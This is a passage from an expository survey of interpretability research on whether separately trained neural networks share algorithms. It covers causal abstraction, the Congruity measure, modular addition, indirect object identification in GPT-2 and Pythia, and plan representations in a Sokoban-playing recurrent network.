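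To compare two networks this way, researchers would have to write down a candidate algorithm, then check whether it scores highly on both. A high score is informative only if the alignment map could not have produced it alone.

### A flexible enough map fits anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. Each layer must map different inputs to different activations. For every possible output, each layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough parts, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's steps.

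Under these assumptions, each layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the base and source inputs from them. The map can then encode the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and convert it into activations that make the network output that answer. The test therefore succeeds even though the network never computed the algorithm's variables.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on a small network that had learned the equality task. One used individual neurons, one was linear, and one was a non-linear neural network. With the linear map, the score for the three-variable algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer held the variables in usable form. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map still scored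 over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task called indirect object identification, in which a prompt such as "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a book to" should end with "Ann". Non-linear maps aligned a simple algorithm for the task with randomly initialised Pythia models at 100% accuracy, although those models couldn't do the task at all. A survey that used maps like these would find a shared algorithm in every pair of networks, including untrained ones.

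Linear maps gave more credible scores. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, these scores rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have supplied part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow unless we already know how networks encode information.

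Given these results, researchers can choose the type of map before they compare networks, and run the same procedure on untrained networks to see how well the map scores when the network has learned nothing. They can also test the map on new kinds of input. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on prompts with one set of names failed to generalise to prompts with another set.

### One network, many explanations

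Restricting the map can still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single mechanism, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These involve different intermediate steps, so it ought to be possible to tell which one the network uses.

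Méloux and colleagues tried both common strategies, one of which starts by looking for a circuit. They tested every sub-network by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

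The other strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for groups of neurons that match its variables. A search with two candidate algorithms found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions are meant to distinguish between algorithms, but here they confirmed two incompatible ones in the same network.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

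These numbers probably overstate how many substantially different accounts there are. The circuit test doesn't require a circuit to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in an unimportant connection. Networks trained to compute several gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks that have to do many things may have fewer alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes this should explain why the problem would go away.

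A difference between two published circuits is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ. Two research teams could study identical copies of one network, apply the same criteria correctly, and describe different mechanisms. Two different networks could also appear to match because each team stopped at the explanation it expected to find. Preferring the simplest explanation might help, but in these experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to justify causally every component they leave out. They also consider a pragmatic response, accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. That may be fine for steering a single model, but it doesn't show whether two models plan alike.

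### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share a high-level algorithm, without first saying what that algorithm is. They call this relation interpretive equivalence. They define an interpretation as a high-level algorithm at a chosen level of description, and an implementation as any network that carries it out. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva therefore compare whole sets of implementations, because there are too many individual circuits to compare.

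Whether two networks have the same mechanism depends on the chosen level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks that behave identically share at least one abstraction, the trivial one that goes from input to output in a single step. If any level of description were allowed, "same algorithm" would therefore mean only "same behaviour", and the measurer and the racer would count as equivalent.

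Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their procedure, Congruity, takes two networks and works as follows:

1. For each network, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Changing these should leave the mechanism intact, so each way of altering them gives a new implementation of the same algorithm.
2. Draw two such variants of the first network, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, and two of the second, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$.
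3. Run the variants on the same inputs, record their hidden activations, and measure how far apart the activations are.
4. Check whether $h_1$ is at least as close to its own sibling $h_1^*$ as it is to $h_2$. Do the same for $h_2$, comparing its distance from $h_2^*$ with its distance from $h_1$.
5. Repeat with new variants. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the proportions of draws in which the first and second networks' variants were closer to their own siblings. The score is

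$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

If the two networks' implementations are thoroughly mixed, a variant is as likely to be closer to an outsider as to its sibling, so both proportions are one half and congruity is 1. If siblings are always closer, both proportions are 1 and congruity is 0.

The distance in step 3 measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the recorded activations, joined across layers,

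$$d(H_1,H_2) = \max\Big(\inf_{\|A\|\le 1}\|AH_1 - H_2\|,\; \inf_{\|B\|\le 1}\|H_1 - BH_2\|\Big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ range over linear maps that do not stretch the activations. Taking the larger of the two errors means that each network has to be predictable from the other. A rotation costs nothing, so storing sums and differences instead of lengths need not push two networks apart.

The congruity score is also 1 when $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0. This could happen if one network's variants formed a tight cluster in the middle of the other's widely scattered variants. The first network's variants would always be closest to each other, while the second network's would be closer to the cluster than to one another. The two sets would get a perfect score even though they would be easy to tell apart. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal such cases.

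### Does Congruity work where the answer is known?

Sun and Toneva tested Congruity on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two algorithms that don't begin by sorting look for duplicates, an approach the researchers class as counting. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two results are equal. With lists of three numbers, 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1 and fails because 1 appears twice.

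The researchers converted each algorithm into a transformer. For each one, they then trained 100 varied networks to reproduce its internal causal structure as well as its output. These networks had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and internal widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour barely distinguished them.

Congruity was high when both sets of networks implemented the same algorithm and low when they did not. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each algorithm with itself, the average for two different sorting algorithms would be lower, but probably still well above 0.01. Congruity therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, which would be useful for planning, where two networks might share some steps and differ in others.

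This is good evidence that the measure can detect algorithms across large differences in architecture. But the researchers had forced each set of 100 networks to share an algorithm and knew which one it was. Ordinary networks may not share an algorithm, and if they do, researchers may not know which one.

### Does it work on trained language models?

For a harder test, Sun and Toneva used indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found that models within each family solve the task similarly, but that the two families use different circuits. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

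Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, and between them it was 0.13. These scores agree with the earlier studies across a wide range of model sizes. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that Congruity had shown to be equivalent. However, Pythia-160M resembled GPT-2 medium more than expected, as Pythia-410M did GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

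The agreement is not fully independent, because congruity requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and Sun and Toneva took that information from the same earlier studies whose conclusions they were checking. The variants also differed less than those in the permutation test, since each was the same trained network with some heads altered. Because they share nearly all their weights, they might resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. That would tend to lower congruity between different models, which makes the high scores within families more impressive and the low scores between families harder to interpret.

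They also compared two tasks within a single model by measuring how closely GPT-2's prediction of different kinds of token resembled its identification of parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, both of which depend heavily on grammar. A similar comparison might show whether a model that plans in two tasks uses one mechanism or two, although no one knew the right answer in advance for the GPT-2 tasks.

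### What Congruity leaves open

Sun and Toneva stress that the first step is easier than finding a full circuit, because a researcher only has to identify some components that don't matter. But a component that matters may appear idle if another compensates when it is ablated, or if the test inputs don't require it. The choice of components also sets the level of description for the comparison, so two teams that alter different components could test for different kinds of equivalence without noticing.

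Another limitation is that Congruity measures only linear similarity, so it would score two networks as different if they ran the same algorithm but encoded its variables in ways that no linear map connects. A more flexible measure would catch such cases but bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar algorithms either. Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$:

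$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d(H_1,H_2) + e.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation can vary, and $e$ collects several error terms, including any difference in the networks' outputs. Few implementations fit a detailed description, so the $\kappa$ terms are small and similar activations imply similar interpretations. If the description is as loose as "forms a plan and then follows it", very different networks fit it, so the $\kappa$ terms are large and similar activations are only weak evidence that the interpretations are similar.

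No one has yet shown that Congruity works on planning. The theory behind it also assumes that both networks perform the same task, so it is better suited to comparing two Sokoban players or two models writing couplets than to comparing one of each. Even a high score would not show what the shared mechanism is, so someone would still have to work out what at least one of the networks does.

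## How often do separately trained networks learn the same circuit?

Researchers have compared many more networks on arithmetic and simple language tasks than on planning. The arithmetic and language results give some idea of how much agreement to expect among planning networks, and at which level of description.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten is one, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network trained on this task receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ below some modulus $p$ and must output $c = a + b \bmod p$. A small network can learn the task perfectly, and mathematicians understand it completely.

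Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms that such networks seemed to learn. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, so that $a$ becomes the point

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = 2\pi k/p,$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. On an ordinary clock face $p$ is 12 and $k$ is 1.

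The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. The network holds only their sines and cosines, so it needs identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, which multiply part of one input by part of the other. Attention can do that multiplication. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

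which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On a 12-hour face, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 4 and 9 all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line through the centre from half past twelve to half past six. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices. This method uses only averages and absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily, and doesn't need to multiply the inputs.

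Its weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score reflects this:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

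The extra factor also gives a way to tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured how much that score varies among pairs the same distance apart, and divided that by how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 for their typical pizza network and 0.85 for their typical clock network. In the pizza network, slightly changing one input's position also had nearly the same effect as slightly changing the other's (a similarity of 0.99), but this was not true in the clock network (0.33).

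The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network had constant attention that did not depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers at many settings between these two. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary occurred at a higher attention strength. All the networks they plotted had perfect accuracy on held-out examples, so their answers did not show which algorithm they had learned.

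Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That may be true of the networks people usually study, but not all networks learn the circle.

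### Were there really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks do the same thing. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency as a single group. The input to each neuron is approximately

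$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi),$$

where training sets the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on just two numbers, $\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b$. These are the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, doubled. If the phases are unrelated, the group keeps four numbers, two for each input.

In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The supposed clock network was therefore adding the points together, as a pizza network would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The two attention settings gave almost the same distribution, concentrated on pairs where $a = b$, as expected if the phases are equal. A different design, which fed in the two inputs side by side without adding them, kept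 all four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this design in the same family, because adding the inputs' coordinates turns the four-dimensional version into the pizza version.

They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This seems persuasive for the first layer, where they looked. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' final scores and how those scores responded to the inputs. Two networks could work the same way in the first layer but differ later in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between inputs. Whether that difference counts as a second algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

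An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coarser description that covers both. It compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together identify one. McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm approximate because the candidates need not share an exact remainder.

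This description is very general, but it does predict that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons. In perceptrons with up to four layers, they could also replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of waves without losing any accuracy. The one large exception to logarithmic growth was in perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or nearly every frequency available. Adding a layer or a learned embedding cut the number sharply, and the researchers do not know why.

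### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is a group operation, which means it combines two elements of a set into a third and follows certain rules. The shuffles of five cards form another group, with 120 elements. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups to test whether they would all learn one general method.

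Their proposed method assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's.

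Each group has a fixed set of basic matrix assignments, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any of them that distinguish the elements well enough, alone or in combination. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of the method in all seven groups, in both perceptrons and transformers, but the networks learned different representations. When they trained 50 perceptrons on the five-card shuffles, changing only the seed, most learned two representations, typically the same two, but some learned more, and the selection varied. None learned the largest, which uses six-by-six matrices. The researchers had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but this was only a loose tendency. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than perceptrons despite having more parameters.

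Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality. The networks learned solutions from one family, but a researcher who had studied one network could not predict exactly which of those solutions another would use. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same features and circuits.

Researchers disagree even about the shared family. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on shuffles of five and six items and found a different method based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, all the shuffles that move the first item to third place form one block. A network that can tell which blocks contain the answer can work it out without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the matrix account, and conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets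 for all groups. They have not tested the groups between the extremes of modular addition and shuffling.

Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with ablations. When they removed the activations corresponding to the main matrix product, the network's loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. This showed that the network needed that information, but evidently didn't show how the network computed it. Méloux and colleagues ran into the same problem with their XOR networks. Stander and colleagues recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

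### Finding the right name

Language models provide a less artificial comparison, since nobody trains them specifically for the tasks that researchers use to study them. Indirect object identification, in which "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a book to" should end with "Ann", is the best-studied case. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Simplified, it has three steps:

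1. Some attention heads detect that "Bob" has already appeared. These are duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which respond to repetition.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later heads away from "Bob", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the circuit also appears in the larger GPT-2 medium. There, it shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit the model uses to answer questions about the colours of objects.

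Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied a different model family, Pythia, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training, so the researchers could follow the circuit over time as well as across model sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept giving the right names.

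Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the circuit still carried out the same three steps after its heads changed. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and compared the effect with that of ablating everything that could have influenced the same point in the circuit. The heads they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% in the final step. These figures stayed fairly stable through the rest of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All but the smallest of these models had duplicate-token heads in their circuits, and larger models tended to use more components.

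A model can therefore keep the same algorithm even as the components that carry it out change. The match between sizes is a little less impressive because all the Pythia models share an architecture and a training dataset. With a score just above 50%, the models could also reach the answer in other ways. Tigges and colleagues say they don't know whether the results would hold outside Pythia.

Comparisons with GPT-2 suggest that they hold only in part. Both families have name movers and S-inhibition heads. Both also have copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small these heads work against the correct answer, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the repeated name. This fits the low congruity that Sun and Toneva found between the two families. "Notice the repeated name, then copy the other one" describes both families, but a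 more detailed account of one would not fully apply to the other.

### Comparing two numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, tested six newer models from three families, ranging from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and looked for the parts of the model that determined its answer. All six models got at least 98% of the questions right.

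The researchers paired each question whose answer was "yes" with one in which the numbers were swapped, then patched activations from the first run into the second. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching one attention head in layer 24 restored 37% of the difference in the model's preference between the two answers, and patching another head in that layer restored 20%. The next best head restored only 7%. When the researchers plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, the "yes" and "no" cases overlapped before layer 24 and separated after it. Steering along the direction that each head wrote could reverse the answer. Both layer 24 heads received input from a head in layer 20.

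The other three Qwen models looked similar. Qwen3-1.7B also had two main heads in one layer, with an earlier head feeding both, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B each had one main head. The main heads' layer differed between models, but in each model the "yes" and "no" cases separated only after those heads acted. Strict one-to-one matching of heads would miss this similarity.

Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B responded to the first digit of each number, as the Qwen models did, but "yes" and "no" separated before the layers containing their most influential heads. In Llama, the separation was visible by layer 13, and the top head was in layer 15. In Gemma, it began around layer 18, and the top head was in layer 25. So these heads seem to pass on or strengthen a signal that earlier layers produced.

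Bhardia and colleagues also describe the computation in Llama and Gemma as spread over many heads. Their scores support this for Gemma, whose top two heads restored 8% and 7%. But Llama's top two restored 23% and 9%, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%). The difference in timing is better evidence that the families differ, but the Qwen models may have had the answer earlier than it appeared, because a plot of two directions can miss a signal in a third.

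The models also differed in more than family. Llama and Gemma were the two largest and the only ones that the researchers labelled as instruction-tuned. The Qwen account does not fit these two models well, but we don't know what they do instead because Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections between heads in them.

### Outside the transformer

The language models discussed so far are all transformers. Mamba, a rival architecture, instead reads text in order and keeps a state that it updates at each token. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features of the two kinds of model and found that most were similar.

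They also compared circuits for induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" and then sees "A" again predicts "B". Mamba's circuit had a structure analogous to the transformer's, but Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position late, when it was reading the next token. Induction is probably one of the behaviours most likely to recur across networks, because it is very useful for predicting text and takes only a few operations.

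### Which kinds of sameness recur

Shared behaviour is the least informative of the four kinds of sameness here, because researchers mostly chose networks that had already mastered the task. Networks of the same design or family often represent similar information and follow the same algorithm, if the algorithm is described in only a few steps. They usually differ in how they implement it. The random seed changes which representations a network uses for shuffles, and further training can change which attention head copies a name.

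Networks from different architectures and model families can also differ in their algorithms, such as in when a signal first becomes available or whether a type of head helps or hurts. Researchers disagree about several of these cases, but the disagreement often disappears under a coarser description. This evidence suggests that retrained copies of a planning network should have similar plan representations, but in different places and numbers. A network of another design might share only the outline of the method. Planning may well vary more than this because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, a complex task allows more possible algorithms than the simple tasks they studied.

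## How does a Sokoban-playing network plan, and do retrained copies plan the same way?

A player can make a Sokoban level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. In the small level below, walls surround the grid, # marks two more wall squares, and the player (P) has to push the box (B) onto the target (T).

```
      1   2   3   4   5
 A    .   .   .   .   .
 B    P   B   .   .   .
 C    .   .   .   #   .
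 D    .   .   .   #   T
```

The player pushes a box by walking into it. The target is below the box and to its right, so pushing the box either down or right brings it closer. But two pushes down, to D2, make the level unsolvable. The player can't push the box back up because it is against the bottom wall, and the wall at D4 blocks the way along the row. The player has to push the box right to B5, walk round to A5, and push it down twice.

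The networks in this section learned from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 playing area. They earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. They lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move. Boxoban's medium and hard levels are mostly ones that earlier trained networks failed to solve.

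### The DRC architecture

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). In DRC(3,3), an encoder turns the picture of the board into activations and passes them to three layers with 32 channels each. The network runs through these layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the activations carry over from one move to the next, so a plan can grow over several moves.

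Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of a recurrent design called long short-term memory. It keeps a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, which it updates as follows:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication square by square. The network computes the four gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by convolution from the encoded board, the neighbouring layer's output and the layer's own previous hidden state. The kernels are three squares wide, so one convolution moves information only one square in any direction. A separate shortcut spreads averages and maximum values across the whole board.

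Most of the network's memory passes through $h$. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state carried over from the previous move with its average value, performance dropped by about 21%. Doing the same to $h$ left the network unable to solve any level.

### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a DRC would store its plan as labels on the squares of the board. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". In the level above, the correct box labels are "right" for B2, "down" for B5 and "never" for D2.

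The smallest probes read only the 32 cell-state values at the square in question. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds; a perfect score is 1. In the second layer, the scores for the four box directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. A control probe that read only the raw contents of the same square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That control is rather weak because a single square gives no information about its surroundings, but a control that read a 3×3 patch still scored only 0.40 to 0.42.

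Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on the whole board's activations to predict the moves one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, yet did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to organise its plan by board square rather than by time step.

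Decoding the box directions after each tick shows routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route went through a short corridor, but the box would have blocked the player's way to another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, the network first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

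The researchers also altered levels partway through. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show. The network even drew routes between boxes and targets when the board had no player, although in some of these levels the plan later faded.

These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such revisions happen. A behavioural test gives more systematic evidence. It used levels in which the tempting first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor and cuts off another box at the far end. The researchers gave the network "thinking steps", in which it processed the board without moving. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of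 the levels without thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. We would expect this if a path has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

### Changing the plan

A probe's weights also give a direction in activation space that researchers can use to steer the network. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. The network normally chose the short route. To make it take the long one, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

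| Route and vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size redirected the network about 30% of the time in most conditions, probably because any disturbance to the short route makes the long one more likely. The difference between the rows is therefore a better measure of the plan's own effect. That difference is large for the player's route in every layer, but only about 25 percentage points for the box's route in the first layer.

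Steering could also improve the network's play. In another 200 levels, the network always blocked a corridor with its first push unless it had time to compute first. Adding a mark to indicate that the player would need to enter the corridor let the network solve levels it otherwise failed. Marking the box that needed to move aside also worked in the third layer, but in the second layer it did no better than random vectors.

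### A plan fifty steps long

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested it on hard Boxoban levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations $h$ at a square by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value $\alpha$:

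$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

These edits changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck against a wall, so the researchers also reported a best-case score. It counts an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions works without causing such an obvious dead end. This score was 82.5% for boxes but only 20.7% for the player's movements. When the intervention stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. The researchers suggest that the edits may have been unstable because they changed one square and left contradictory information on the others.

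The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most starting within the first five moves. They suspected that training had taught the network to circle so that it would have more ticks to extend its plan.

Several results support this. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes without a cycle. The plan then improved faster during the cycle and grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 outside cycles. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with thinking steps of the same length, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least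 60% of levels.

They also retrained the network with an extra action that let it stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more the network used the action, but the total time it spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant. Mistakes alone would not easily explain why the network circled less as it stood still more, though some of the circles may be mistakes.

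The extra thinking time keeps the network from pushing boxes too early. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network could solve only with these steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

### Path channels

Probes combine many activations, so they don't show which parts of the network hold the plan. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined each of the same network's 96 hidden-state channels and sorted them into groups.

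| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Future player movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions | 29 |
| The next move, marked at the player's square | 4 |
| The next move, spread across the whole board | 4 |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Some are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers corrected for this shift when reading them.

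Each direction has several channels, partly because a square may need to hold more than one instruction. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and another has to cross it later going down. Short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, hold the first push, and a long-term channel holds the second. While the short-term "right" channel is active, it suppresses the short-term "down" channel through the $j$ gate. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second instruction moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

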